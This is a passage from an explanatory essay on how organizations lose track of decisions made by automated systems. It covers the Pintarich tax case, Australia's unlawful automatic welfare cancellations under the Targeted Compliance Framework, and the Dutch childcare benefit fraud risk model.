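# When organizations no longer know which decisions their automated systems are making

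## What it means to know which decisions software makes

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that an organization's employees once made case by case, such as whether a student gets a grant, a driver owes a fine, or a bank approves a loan. The software may be a large machine-learning model or a formula in a spreadsheet. Government agencies adopted it early because they handle huge numbers of similar cases under written rules, and companies now use it in hiring, lending, insurance and refunds. Most debate about it is over whether the outcomes are fair or accurate.

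Some organizations could not even list the decisions their software makes, usually because they handed those decisions over gradually. For example, a program first stored records, then sorted them, then proposed outcomes for staff to accept or reject. After some years, the staff had stopped rejecting any. Nobody ever formally transferred the decision to the software, so no document records the change.

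### Decisions, rules and delegation

A decision settles what happens to a particular person or target. It is automated if software determines the outcome, or if staff almost always accept the outcome that software recommends. A decision rule specifies which outcome follows from the inputs, such as "refuse if the score is below 580". A delegated decision is one that the responsible body has handed to a person, a supplier or a program to make in its name.

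Delegation and automation only partly overlap. A tax commissioner who authorises an officer to waive interest has delegated a decision without automating anything. A decision can also be automated without being delegated, when staff follow a program so regularly that the program makes the decision, though nobody with authority assigned it that role.

Public bodies have a legal reason to know which decisions their software makes. In Australia, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express authority in that legislation. Parliament has granted this authority piece by piece. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper, *Use of automated decision making by government*, counts 46 instances in primary legislation, only some of which include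 safeguards. There is still no general framework, but Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a private member's bill, would create one for government.

Discretion is the legal power to choose between outcomes after weighing a person's circumstances. A program that applies preset criteria to everyone can remove that power without any change in the law. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) tells officials who commission bills authorising automation that Senate committees check whether such bills would do this.

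The line between software that helps and software that decides is harder to draw. Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), has had to try because, from 10 December 2026, organizations under the Privacy Act must describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that use a person's information and could significantly affect that person's rights or interests. It applies whether a program makes the decision alone or produces output that is a key factor in a human's decision. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline. The duty applies if the score is a key factor in whose call a worker answers first. It does not apply to a formula in the same spreadsheet that only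 calculates a caller's age from a date of birth.

This distinction is sensible, but making it requires some knowledge of how staff behave. One office could treat a score as a key factor while everyone in the next office ignores the same score, and the spreadsheet would not show the difference.

### A letter without a conclusion behind it

An Australian tax case shows that the ordinary idea of a decision fits this kind of work badly. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer took on the request and, in phone calls with Pintarich and the accountant, also discussed a date for paying the tax.

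On 8 December the office sent Pintarich a letter in a deputy commissioner's name. It contained an agreement to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January. This "payout figure" included estimated interest. Pintarich's bank lent him money based on the letter, and he paid on time. The office then told him that the waiver request was still under review. It refused nearly all of the request in 2015 and granted a partial waiver in 2016.

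The officer had entered some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system had composed the letter and sent it from another location. He had not read the letter and could not explain to the court how the sentence about interest got into it. He also testified that he had never decided the waiver request, because he wrongly believed that he had no authority over so large a sum.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer argued before the Federal Court of Australia that a computer-generated letter from the tax office had already waived the interest he owed, so the office had nothing left to decide in 2016. All three judges thought he had read the letter in the natural way, but he lost. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, in the majority, held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses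 it, and nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. They accepted that an officer had decided to allow more time for payment and that the letter followed from this, so the ruling is narrower than a rule that a computer-generated letter is not a decision.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown its letters by pointing to a gap between what an officer thought and what a system printed. He also wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when outcomes can arise without human thought. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr was sceptical because human and automated work already depended so much on each other. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Campbell,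 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

Under the majority's test, the less thought anyone gives to an outcome, the weaker the argument that the agency decided it. Parliament can close this gap by statute, and Kerr cited a law on business names that treats a computer's output as the agency's own decision. The majority also acknowledged that its description of a decision might not suit every legal issue. But Kerr's approach is more useful for counting what an organization does to people, because it includes refusals that nobody thought about.

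### Three questions about knowledge

To know which decisions software makes, an organization needs to know that software is making a given decision, what rule it applies, and who can change that rule or stop the program.

An organization may be able to answer one of these questions but not another. The Hobart officer knew that software wrote his letters, and he said there were hundreds of templates. He did not know what had put interest into this letter, and the court had no evidence of which templates he had used or what their terms were. Neither judgment names a person who could have changed the templates.

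Outsiders often cannot tell whether an organization uses software to make decisions at all. In October 2025 the OAIC reviewed 23 government agencies that had statutory authority to automate decisions. It found that 17% disclosed on their websites that they used this authority. Other sources suggested that another 9% were automating decisions without having disclosed it, and the reviewers could not tell whether the remaining 74% were. These figures measure what agencies publish rather than what they know. An agency that discloses nothing may know exactly which decisions it automates, or may never have used its authority. People affected by its decisions cannot distinguish either case from one in which the agency has lost track of what it automates.

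It is harder to tell who controls a decision when a supplier is involved. Under the new Australian duty, the responsible organization is the one that "arranged for" the program, even if another company runs it. An employer that buys a system to rank job applicants has arranged for it. The regulator also includes an employer that merely permits its managers to draft performance assessments with a chatbot, if those assessments determine promotions. A personnel department could easily leave this use off a list of its decision systems. The duty begins ten weeks after the publication of the OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). It is a light duty. The organization must update its privacy policy, but it need not notify the individual, who gains no right to contest the outcome.

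### A constructed example: the lender's queue

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a year. It buys risk scores that rank applicants by their estimated chance of default, with higher scores for safer applicants. It intends the scores only to sort the queue so that easy approvals go out quickly. Someone on the software team colours every score below 580 red to make the list easier to read. Each year 3,000 applications come up red.

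In the first year, loan officers read every file. They refuse 2,400 of the red applicants and 600 of the others, for a total of 3,000 refusals. They approve the remaining 600 red applicants because something in their files explains their scores, such as a divorce or an old debt since cleared.

By the third year the officers have learned that most red files end in refusal, and the lender measures officers on speed. They open only 300 of the red files, approving 60 and refusing 240. They refuse the other 2,700 straight from the list, with one click each. Among the files not marked red, they read the doubtful ones and refuse 40. The officers' decisions now match the colour in 9,900 of 10,000 cases, though every refusal still carries an officer's name.

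In the fourth year, a manager notices how much clicking the staff do. She asks the software team to have the system refuse red applications automatically, and accurately describes the change as a time saving. In the fifth year, the lender launches a credit card. The card team has 5,000 applicants and no lending history of its own, so it connects to the loan system's check and uses the same cut-off. The check refuses 2,000 of the applicants, and staff refuse 20 more after reading the files.

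| Year | Applications | Refusals | Refusals after a person read the file | Refusals no person considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: score sorts the queue | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 3: staff follow the score | 10,000 | 2,980 | 280 | 2,700 |
| 4: automatic cut-off | 10,000 | 3,040 | 40 | 3,000 |
| 5: card reuses the cut-off | 15,000 | 5,060 | 60 | 5,000 |

The manager's request is the only step that resembles a choice to automate refusals, but it added just 300 to the 2,700 that nobody was considering even before then, so she could truthfully say she had changed almost nothing. Most of the change had happened earlier, out of habit, and no document recorded it.

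She did remove a source of evidence, though. In the third year officers still approved 60 red applicants, and the lender could see whether they repaid. With the cut-off in place, it lends to no one below 580, so it collects no new evidence on whether 580 is the right number.

Five years on, the card team believes that it runs an eligibility check and would be surprised that it refuses 2,000 people by a rule. A programmer could find the 580 in a minute but would need longer to find a reason for it, because the number began as a choice of colour. If the loan manager lowers the cut-off to 560, she will also change who gets a credit card, probably without knowing it.

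### Why the drift goes unnoticed

The Dutch student grant system went through much the same sequence, over a longer period and with real students. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces its history from the time when officials judged each applicant in person. In the mid-1960s the agency began using computers to store information and print decisions. Each step it automated then forced it to standardise the step before. A template for the decision letter requires fixed categories of outcome, which require a standard assessment, which in turn requires a fixed list of facts to collect. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed.

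A new statute set out the process in detail only in 1986, about two decades after the machines were introduced. From then on, the computer decided without any official's input unless the student filed an objection. Bovens and Zouridis wrote that politicians had approved the budgets and amendments along the way, but that there was never an explicit debate about whether the change was desirable.

Their main point is that discretion moved from the agency's caseworkers to the people who designed the system, who had to choose definitions, give vague legal terms a precise meaning and decide which databases to connect. These choices affect every applicant at once and look like technical work. The lender's red band is a small example of such a choice. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later described organizations that once employed masses of caseworkers as system-level bureaucracies, in which work is no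 longer organized around human judgment of each case.

Automation bias, the readiness of people to accept a computer's suggestion and stop looking for reasons against it, contributes to this process. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found in 2000 that the legal quality of decisions improved when an expert system gave full support. Most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis inferred that the half-automated office, with a person at the screen, may be the worst available arrangement. One finding about the expert systems of that period doesn't show how strong the bias is elsewhere, though it does fit the lender's third year, when the officers were still in place but had stopped reading.

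The usual remedy is human review, in which a person checks a software output before or after it takes effect. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require. He argued that the policies therefore create a false sense of security about systems that nobody should have adopted, and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the human reviewer. Green would instead require the institution to show beforehand that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. The invented lender would have satisfied a rule that an officer must confirm every refusal, since its officers confirmed all 2,980 refusals in its third year.

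Complaints might have exposed the problem if they had reached someone who could act on them. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a note on Dan Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine*, takes its title from Davies's term for structures that absorb the consequences of a decision so that no one can be held to account for it. Such structures don't require software. When a hotel executive cuts the cleaning staff and a guest arrives to find the room not ready, the clerk at the desk can offer a voucher but has no way to tell the executive. Davies considers this broken link between the people affected by a decision and the operation of the system essential to an accountability sink. He also holds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By that standard, the card team's telephone staff are accountable for nothing. The loan manager could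 change the cut-off but never hears from card applicants.

### The case for the machine

The clerks whom software replaced could not always have stated their decision rules either. Bovens and Zouridis report that officials at the old Dutch grants department granted a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw students arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Traffic police chose between a warning and a ticket partly by the impression the driver made. Applicants probably could not have discovered such reasons, let alone compared them across thousands of files.

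A coded rule can be tested in ways that a clerk cannot. An auditor can run last year's applications through it again, change one input to see whether the decision changes, or count how many people a different cut-off would have let through. Courts can also review it. The designers of the Dutch student finance system translated the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and the administrative court rejected their interpretation. If officials had each applied their own reading of the rules, the court would have had no single interpretation to reject.

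I think this is an important point in software's favour, and probably a decisive one where the rule is short and someone maintains it. But this advantage depends on traceability, the ability to follow a decision back to the rule, data, law and person behind it. The lender's cut-off was easy to read, yet no one had read it. A machine-learned score is even harder to trace, because an auditor can test its behaviour but may find no reason written in it.

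An automated system can also harm more people than a prejudiced clerk, who affects only his own caseload. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists a large volume of inaccurate decisions in a short period among the risks of automation. Automated decisions can be rigid as well. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. After 1990 the law no longer allowed this, and the collection agency was not equipped to do it.

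Bovens and Zouridis wanted agencies to publish their decision trees and checklists online, and parliaments to review how designers had translated the law into code. Organizations now keep, or at least promise, several such records. An algorithm register is a public list describing the automated systems that an organization or government uses. A decision inventory is a survey of an organization's decision systems, made for its own management or for a legislature. A decision log records each decision's inputs, rule version, outcome and any human action. Several frameworks now specify what a log should contain.

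A register, an inventory and a log would have shown different things at the lender. A register entry written in the first year would describe a tool that sorts a queue, and could easily still be on the website in the fifth. The compilers of an inventory would find the cut-off if they asked the software team as well as the loan officers. The 2,700 refusals of the third year would appear only in a log, and only if it recorded whether the officer had opened each file.

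## Australia: benefit cancellations that continued after the law changed

In April 2022, Australia's Parliament gave officials a choice about whether to cancel certain unemployed people's benefits, but the software kept cancelling them automatically. It cut off 964 people before the government stopped it in July 2024. The order was reversed in the Dutch student grant office, where the computer took over about two decades before the statute reflected the change.

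The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss compulsory job-seeking tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and runs the computer system. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, imposes the financial penalties. Contractors known as providers help people look for work and report those who miss a task. The main account of what went wrong is *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

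### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

The compulsory tasks, which the government calls mutual obligations, include attending appointments, agreeing to a job plan and applying for a minimum number of jobs. For most people a provider sets the tasks and reports whether they have done them. Everyone starts in the Green Zone. Someone who misses a task without a valid reason receives a demerit and enters the Warning Zone. Each demerit lasts six months.

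The provider and Services Australia are each supposed to check whether the tasks are realistic. The provider interviews the job seeker after the third demerit, and Services Australia carries out its own assessment after the fifth. If the agency finds that the job seeker cannot manage the tasks, it clears the demerits and the person returns to the Green Zone. A person it finds capable enters the Penalty Zone.

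There, the software suspends the payment as soon as a provider reports a failure. A Services Australia officer then investigates whether the person had a reasonable excuse, such as illness, domestic violence or having nowhere safe to live. If the officer finds none, the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third ends the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. A person who goes three months without a failure returns to the Green Zone.

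If an officer finds no reasonable excuse for a third failure, they record the failure in the computer system, which then automatically cancels the payment. People whose payments are cancelled have little to fall back on. The Commonwealth Ombudsman put the main benefit at no more than $836.50 a fortnight outside exceptional cases, below an estimated poverty line of $978 for a single adult.

### From "must" to "may"

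Until 2022, the automatic step matched the statute. Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 required officials to impose the penalty once they were satisfied that the person had persistently failed to meet obligations and had no reasonable excuse. Officials had no discretion after making those two findings, so a program could impose the penalty.

An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may". Officials now had discretion, so they also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response to a person's failure. The government's explanatory memorandum referred to penalties that would have no practical effect or would otherwise be inappropriate, and gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment with a provider but turns up later the same day.

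Suppose this job seeker had overslept, and it was their third failure in the Penalty Zone. Under the old wording, an officer who rejected oversleeping as an excuse had to cancel the payment. The new wording allowed the officer to reject the excuse but still not cancel the payment, because the person came in that afternoon. The system accounted for the officer's decision about the excuse, but not the separate decision about whether to cancel.

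| Question after a third failure | Law until April 2022 | Law from 8 April 2022 | Practice until July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person have a reasonable excuse? | An officer decides | An officer decides | An officer decided |
| If not, does the payment stop? | Yes, always | An officer decides | The system stopped it |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised both the software, which cancelled payments without allowing for a discretionary decision, and the officers, who never attempted to make one. He concluded that the cancellations were contrary to law.

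Automation itself was legal, because social security law lets the department's secretary use computer programs to make decisions and treats their output as the secretary's own. That closes the kind of gap that led Joseph Pintarich to lose his case, but it does not make a decision lawful if it skips a required step. In guidance to agencies, the Ombudsman acknowledges that the courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and advises agencies not to automate a discretion until they have taken independent legal advice. DEWR admitted that it had given no legal consideration to how the amendment would affect automated cancellations.

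### What each team assumed

The department itself had asked for the amendment. Its policy staff wanted the law to fit an existing practice, in which officers quickly restored a payment if they accepted an excuse shortly after the cancellation. They did not intend to change how anything worked, and in February 2025 DEWR was still citing that intention as its reason for leaving its processes alone. The wording Parliament passed was much broader than the policy staff had intended.

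The policy team knew that the system cancelled payments automatically, and assumed that the department's lawyers knew it too. The lawyers knew that the new wording did not support automatic cancellation, and assumed that the policy team understood this, so neither team noticed the conflict. According to DEWR, the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". The department gave these explanations to an investigator about four years after the drafting, and they may make the events seem simpler than they were. DEWR gave the Commonwealth Ombudsman no evidence of its consultation procedures from the time.

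In April 2021 DEWR sent Services Australia a draft of the Bill, which replaced "must" with "may". Its email explained that "may" would allow more flexibility, but that DEWR did not want to change any processes at that stage. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" that the two agencies meet. They met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the Bill would support existing processes rather than change them, that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts, and that the agencies could reassess if any emerged.

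Services Australia raised nothing further, and the government introduced the Bill on 27 May. The agency could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had satisfied itself. He acknowledged that the provision was a small part of a large Bill that officials were preparing quickly, but thought Services Australia had accepted DEWR's account too readily.

The query failed because it was about the effect of a word, but the answer was about what DEWR intended. An officer could have settled the matter by tracing a single case of a third failure through the system to see where the new choice would fit. Unlike the lender's card team, who did not know that software was refusing their applicants, DEWR's policy staff knew what their software did. They missed the conflict because they believed they already knew what the law would require.

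### Why the quality checks could not see it

Both agencies checked their decisions. DEWR reviewed demerits and compliance histories, trained decision-makers and tested the software before each release. The tests compared the software with its business rules, the written instructions that programmers turn into code. Nobody had revised those instructions to reflect the new discretion, so software that cancelled benefits automatically would still pass the tests. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no assurance that the tests also compared the software with the law.

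Services Australia had a system for checking whether legislation supported each decision, but the agency believed that automatic cancellation complied with the legislation. A checker who found a third failure, no reasonable excuse and a cancelled payment would probably have judged the decision correct. Another team investigated cases in which a customer had suffered serious harm, but it looked for signs such as poor administration, which these cancellations would not have shown. DEWR's agreement with Services Australia required only case studies of penalties, and only when DEWR asked for them.

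The people who lost their payments were not in a good position to find the error either. *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, describes the template for the cancellation letter. The template gave the lack of a reasonable excuse as the reason for the decision, without further detail, and put the right of review in small print at the end. A recipient who argued about the excuse would have been contesting the only question an officer had considered. Nothing in the letter's explanation would have suggested that the officer had a second choice to make.

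### Ten months from warning to pause

In September 2023, external lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue found the problem and warned that the cancellations might be unlawful. Two months earlier, a Royal Commission had published its report on Robodebt, a government scheme that used averaged income data to raise debts automatically against welfare recipients. In a passage that the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, the commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm Robodebt did.

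DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice on the cancellations. A draft arrived in March 2024, and the secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July. The final advice came in September, a year after the warning. The Ombudsman was not sure that DEWR should have stopped at once in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. But he thought the draft advice gave DEWR enough to act on, and that by waiting it chose to leave the risk with job seekers. This criticism seems fair, because each further cancellation could cost someone a month's income and a pause would have done the department little harm.

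DEWR did not publicly announce the pause in July. It disclosed it in a quarterly data release on 28 November, the day after its staff briefed the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office. The Ombudsman saw a Services Australia letter dated 7 February 2025 that still warned a job seeker that another failure could lead to cancellation, although the government had suspended that penalty seven months earlier. DEWR's guidelines for providers apparently did not mention the pause until June 2025.

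On 24 September 2024 DEWR paused a second set of cancellations, those made under section 42AM, a related provision for people who do not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks of being told to. The software had been counting the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two days too few. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the system cancelled another 45 people's payments after the pause. DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes and added daily manual checks. By this time it knew which decision the software was making but could not reliably stop it.

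Those 45 people are not among the 964 who lost their payments under section 42AF(2) between April 2022 and July 2024. Where the figure 9,642 appears, it is 964 run together with the mark for footnote 2, which directly follows the number in the first Ombudsman report. The second report counts 985 unlawful decisions affecting the 964, so some lost their payments more than once.

First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using provider services. The missing discretion affected every cancellation equally, so the disparity must have arisen mostly at the earlier stages that determined who reached a third penalty.

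The number of people wrongly cut off under section 42AM could be far larger. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted concerns about these cancellations but did not investigate them. It cited a September 2025 *Guardian* story whose headline referred to more than 300,000 illegal cancellations.

### What Deloitte found in the system

In December 2024 DEWR commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the whole framework. The original design used a rules engine, in which the program reads its conditions from an organised set of rules. Over the years DEWR's programmers had instead written the conditions for many fixes directly into the program. Deloitte found thousands of lines of duplicate, conflicting and needlessly complex code. The system had no comprehensive design register or traceability map to show which part carried out which rule, so any change required manual work across several databases.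 Deloitte attributed some, but not all, of this to the lack of a maintenance budget.

According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), DEWR had documents listing more than 370 business rules but had not consistently connected the rules to the law or policy behind them. The list also mixed rules about people's obligations with rules that only kept the software running. To find out why the system had penalised somebody, staff had to reverse engineer the case from technical records.

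The same report found no records of human decision-making where the law required it. Records of decisions about excuses may have existed at Services Australia without being available to DEWR, the department responsible for the framework. Services Australia officers must record an explanation when they reject an excuse, and the Ombudsman watched recordings of four of their investigations, but Deloitte's interviews were with DEWR staff. Records of the decision to cancel could hardly have existed, because nobody was making that decision. Deloitte found no sign that the system had ever included a function for exercising discretion, or that anyone had switched one off.

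DEWR had already reported three "IT defects" that had affected at least 1,326 people, separate from the 964 cancellations. Deloitte concluded that two of the three were not technical faults. The code worked as designed in 2018, but its designers had translated the policy badly. DEWR's technicians had introduced the third defect while repairing one of the others. Deloitte said these findings made it more confident in the system's technical stability and less confident in its logic. A programmer looking for bugs would have missed the two policy errors because the code was working as designed.

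Deloitte's documents describe the oldest of these flaws as undetected for five years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, however, reports that in April 2020 DEWR's IT staff identified an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. Program staff uncovered the resulting penalties in July 2023, and the fixes followed in August and September. If both accounts are right, only the people who ran the program had failed to detect the flaw. As late as May 2025, after the secretary had described the problems in public, senior officials directly accountable for the program did not know of the deficiencies, according to a Deloitte finding that Brookes quotes in *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*.

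Brookes also reports that Deloitte compared Australia with New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. None of the other four countries relied on heavy automation to enforce such obligations, though Dutch authorities have used fraud risk scores to choose whom to investigate.

Deloitte argued that the IT defects did not justify suspending the whole framework. It calculated that the 1,326 known victims represented an error rate below 0.01%, lower than in manual data processing. This calculation makes the system look more accurate than it was. The framework covers about 640,000 people in an average month, and 1,326 is about 0.2% of that number. A rate below 0.01% seems to require counting each person again every month for five years. The calculation also includes only detected errors, and the system's errors were hard to detect. It leaves out the 964 as well, although the error rate among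 cancellations under section 42AF(2) between April 2022 and July 2024 was 100%.

Deloitte reissued both documents from its review on 26 September 2025 to correct faulty citations and reference entries, and in the *Final Report* it also corrected its summary of the Amato case, a court challenge to Robodebt. Press reports attributed the faulty references to generative AI, but Deloitte did not explain in the reissue notices how the errors arose. It maintains that the corrections did not affect its findings. The errors are a reason to treat its survey of academic literature with caution, but the findings about the code rest on other evidence, including DEWR's documents and interviews with its staff. The department also accepted that it had failed to translate the law adequately into its system.

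### The decisions that came before

In December 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the earlier steps that had led to cancellation. Many of these were decisions delegated to providers, who can record demerits and suspend payments for the government. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone. It rejected 27% of them after speaking to the job seeker. The most common reasons were medical conditions and confusion about what the person had to do, or where and when.

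The officers' review changed thousands of outcomes, so they were clearly not rubber-stamping cases, although Ben Green's criticism of human oversight might lead one to expect that. But their review left out one last question, which the software then decided.

The review also depended heavily on how well job seekers could explain their circumstances to a stranger by phone. From July to September 2024, Services Australia found that 51% of the people it assessed after a fifth demerit could not meet the requirements in their job plans. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was information the person had only just disclosed. In the interviews the Ombudsman observed, the background recorded by providers was thin and generic. A person who was ill, frightened or not fluent in English could easily fail to mention the fact that would have changed the result.

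DEWR knew little about how its providers were using their powers. It could not tell the Ombudsman how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged, or how complaints about providers had ended, because its records did not hold this in a usable form. Early in the investigation it described an app that flagged suspicious patterns, such as a sudden rise in demerits, but it later corrected itself and said the app was not finished. ACOSS (2025), the national body for community welfare groups, called the lack of robust independent oversight unacceptable in a system that pays providers $1.2 billion a year.

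The Ombudsman also examined the compensation for the 964 people. DEWR reviewed each case and recommended compensation only if an official who used the discretion properly would not have cancelled the payment. By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended immediate compensation for 651 people, and 604 of them had received a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each.

DEWR argued that the government's compensation scheme covers actual loss, and that some people might have lost their payments lawfully. But this approach required officials to make a judgment years later that nobody had made at the time. If the files held too little evidence, the job seeker had to supply the rest. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this unfair and unreasonable because the agencies had made the error. DEWR's first letter did not tell people when their payments had been cancelled.

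### What resumed in October 2026

DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) promised that human decision-makers would consider each person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment for missed obligations, and that the department would remove automation where the law requires it. The government set aside $44 million for these changes and for repairs to the system, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

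DEWR (2026) confirmed that suspensions for refusing work and cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks resumed on 26 October 2026. These cancellations are made under section 42AM, the power under which the software cut off 45 people during a pause. Cancellations under section 42AF(2), the power used in the 964 unlawful cases, had not resumed. DEWR expects to bring back the remaining powers in early 2027.

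The promise of human involvement applies most clearly to the powers still on hold, because the department's secretary, Duggan (2026), discussed it in connection with them in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. For the two powers that were about to resume, he listed software changes, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards, all subject to testing. Those measures may be enough if section 42AM leaves less to judgment, but relying on them makes the accuracy of the software especially important.

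Welfare groups opposed the restart. Several of them sit on DEWR's reference group for the framework, and in the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) they complained that their questions remained unanswered. They also noted that officials had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the resumed rules in a single year before the pause. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported their objection that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decision-making.

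DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation in the same month. It is using its own data to find the people most likely to qualify, though anyone affected by an incorrect cancellation can apply.

The 2022 Act that changed "must" to "may" also required the secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding standards for fairness, transparency and privacy in digital employment services. The framework was still not in place when the cancellations resumed in October 2026. DEWR had drafted one by 2023, then put it aside to wait for the government's wider response to Robodebt. It consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the replies when the cancellations resumed.

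## The Netherlands: fraud risk scores that chose whom to investigate

The Dutch benefits agency used a model to score applications for fraud risk. Officials investigated the applicants with the highest scores and decided what each person would receive. In Australia, by contrast, an officer investigated a missed obligation and software then cancelled the payment.

Toeslagen, the agency that pays towards the childcare costs of about 583,000 households, was then part of the tax authority. It pays in advance, largely on trust, and reclaims any overpayment later. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, writes in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that political choices shifted the agency's attention towards fraud from 2011. The agency focused on fraud even more after a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch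 addresses and claimed benefits in their names. In April 2013 the agency began using what it called the risk classification model.

The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, as Amnesty International reported in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The scandal brought down the government. These facts alone do not establish how much of the harm came from the model and how much from the law that officials applied afterwards.

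### How the model produced a score

Each month the agency's main computer system drafted payment decisions, and the agency ran them through the model before paying, the finance ministry told parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). The drafts contained the facts that determine the benefit, such as income, household and childcare costs. The agency added other data, such as the number of people registered at the applicant's address. The model compared each application on a few dozen indicators, including the type of childcare, its distance from the home, debts from earlier benefits, whether the applicant had a partner, and whether the applicant was Dutch.

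Staff chose the indicators, but the model set their weights from thousands of past applications that caseworkers had judged correct or incorrect. For example, if incorrect applications more often involved a long trip to childcare, the model identified the distance at which the difference became clear, perhaps 10 kilometres, and raised the scores of applications with longer trips. Parents who paid only a small share of the childcare bill often scored higher, because caseworkers had found more errors among them. Each round of training produced a scorecard listing the points for every indicator. An application's points together gave a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

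The agency retrained the model on newer cases, including applications that the model itself had selected. This can become circular, because caseworkers find errors only in the files they open. The agency also added some randomly chosen applications, which would have reduced the problem, but the ministry did not say how many. A caseworker's judgment also did not always show that a parent had made a mistake. The agency sometimes lost parents' papers and wrongly cut their benefit as a result, and the model could then have been trained on those cases as examples of incorrect applications.

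The ministry wrote that Toeslagen selected as many of the highest-scoring applications as its caseworkers could handle, so no fixed score triggered an investigation. According to the regulator's report, Toeslagen said that it checked in principle every application scoring above 0.8, then added the next highest scorers. A parent's chance of being investigated therefore depended partly on how many caseworkers were free that month. The report also mentions a monthly list of 100 applications, but the list cannot have been that length throughout, because Toeslagen selected about 26,000 childcare applications over 80 months, or roughly 325 a month.

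### What a high score led to

Caseworkers received the selected files without the score or the reason for the selection. They checked each application against the legal requirements and, if something looked wrong, asked the parent for proof. During the check, the agency withheld first payments and increases. New applicants sometimes waited several months for their first payment, which the ministry admitted could put them in financial difficulty. Parents who already received the benefit kept getting the old amount.

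Hiding the score kept caseworkers from deferring to it, but they still knew that the system had selected the file, and they could not tell the parent why. When Toeslagen tested a replacement on 500 rent benefit applications in 2021, it told caseworkers why the system had selected each one, so that they could look for a particular mistake and explain it to the applicant.

The agency later counted the outcomes in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model had selected almost 93,000 applications, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. This figure does not by itself show that the model was good at finding errors, because it includes parents who lost money when papers did not arrive. In some procedures the agency stopped the benefit when it sent a reminder,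 although the law required it to wait until the reminder's deadline had passed. People filed only 3,700 objections. In a sample of 600 childcare files that the model had selected, 67 applicants objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded.

The agency could also keep checking someone whom the model had selected only once. Caseworkers could flag the person for "deviating treatment", which sent every later application or change to a caseworker. They did this in 233 of the 600 files, without clear instructions on when to use the flag. They asked for new evidence in only seven of those cases.

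### Why selection did not look like a decision

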